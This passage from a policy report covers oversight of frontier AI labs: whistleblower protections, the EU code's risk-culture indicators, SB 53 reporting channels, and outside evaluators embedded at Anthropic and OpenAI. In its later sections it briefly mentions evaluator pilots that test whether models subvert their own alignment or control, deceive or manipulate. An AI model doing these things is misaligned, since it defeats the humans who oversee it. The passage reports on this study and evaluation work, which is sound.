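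Chuck Grassley argued for his bill by saying that severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage staff from going to the government, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. A federal law could fix that and cover employees outside California, but it could not help employees whose leaders have convinced them that there is nothing to report.

### The European code and company channels

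The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with leaders' influence more directly. The European Commission released it in July 2025 as a way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as voluntary, and the Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

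Companies that sign the code's safety chapter commit to promoting a healthy "risk culture", and the code gives examples of what this might look like. Leaders would set the tone by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff, and people could challenge decisions about risk. Staff would have enough independence, and the right incentives, to discourage excessive risk-taking. The company would tell workers about its whistleblower policy every year and would not retaliate against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. Anonymous surveys would show that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to take them and understand the framework.

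Surveys like these could reveal fear that petitions and resignations miss. However, a lab would also do very well on them if its chief executive had talked everyone out of worrying, because staff with no concerns would still say that they understood the framework and felt comfortable raising concerns. The surveys would be a better test if they also measured how likely employees thought serious harm was, and if the answers were compared with those of outside experts. The code offers its list as a set of indicators, so a company has some freedom to choose which ones to show.

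Another indicator is that staff use the company's reporting channels and that the company acts on what they report. SB 53 requires large developers to have a channel through which covered employees can report dangers anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. The monthly updates should help counter the feeling that speaking up is useless. The quarterly reports give directors a source of information independent of the chief executive, which OpenAI's board could have used in 2023.

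These channels have limits that no policy can remove. If only five people have seen a test result, an anonymous report about it has at most five likely authors. A quarter is a long time in AI development, so a company could train or release a model before the directors hear of the concern. The company also still decides what to do about it.

### Outsiders with an employee's access

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators are most useful where staff think alike. If the 20 employees in the earlier example all share one view, they have a 10% chance of raising an alarm. Adding an outside team with an independent 50% chance of raising one would increase the overall chance to 55%. If the 20 employees judged independently, the same team would increase it only from 88% to 94%.

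Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October that it was giving a team from METR "employee-like access". The six-person team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors, but each has a narrower task.

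| Evaluators | Company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto reports |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays, but Apollo can explain the limits of its work |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing internal alignment tests | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |

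Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. The pilot will cover training, testing and use inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower pilot on whether OpenAI's own tests are good enough to catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

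NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and was glad the programme existed, but agreed that it fell short of the pledge. He noted that OpenAI had presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's promise. OpenAI called this a first phase, so it may still widen access. Meanwhile, employees have another promise to compare with what followed.

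Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment, which shows how much restrictions on publishing can matter. The company said it was removing information that could help other AI developers go faster, a legitimate concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which they seldom know when they read a chief executive's memo.

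Outsiders still have to take a lot on trust. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it was premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety. Companies rarely make precise claims about risk that outsiders could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. On this view, even an evaluator with full access has to rely on judgement, and outsiders can't check that judgement without seeing the evidence. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant.

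Evaluators can also come to share a company's outlook. They sit beside its staff for months and hear many of the same explanations, and Miles Brundage found it hard to be impartial about people he worked with every day. Rotating the teams would help prevent this, and so would asking evaluators to record their own risk estimates before they talk to executives. But even evaluators who stay independent can only report what they find, because the published arrangements do not give them the power to stop a launch. If OpenAI delays a report, the public may learn of a danger only after the model is in use.
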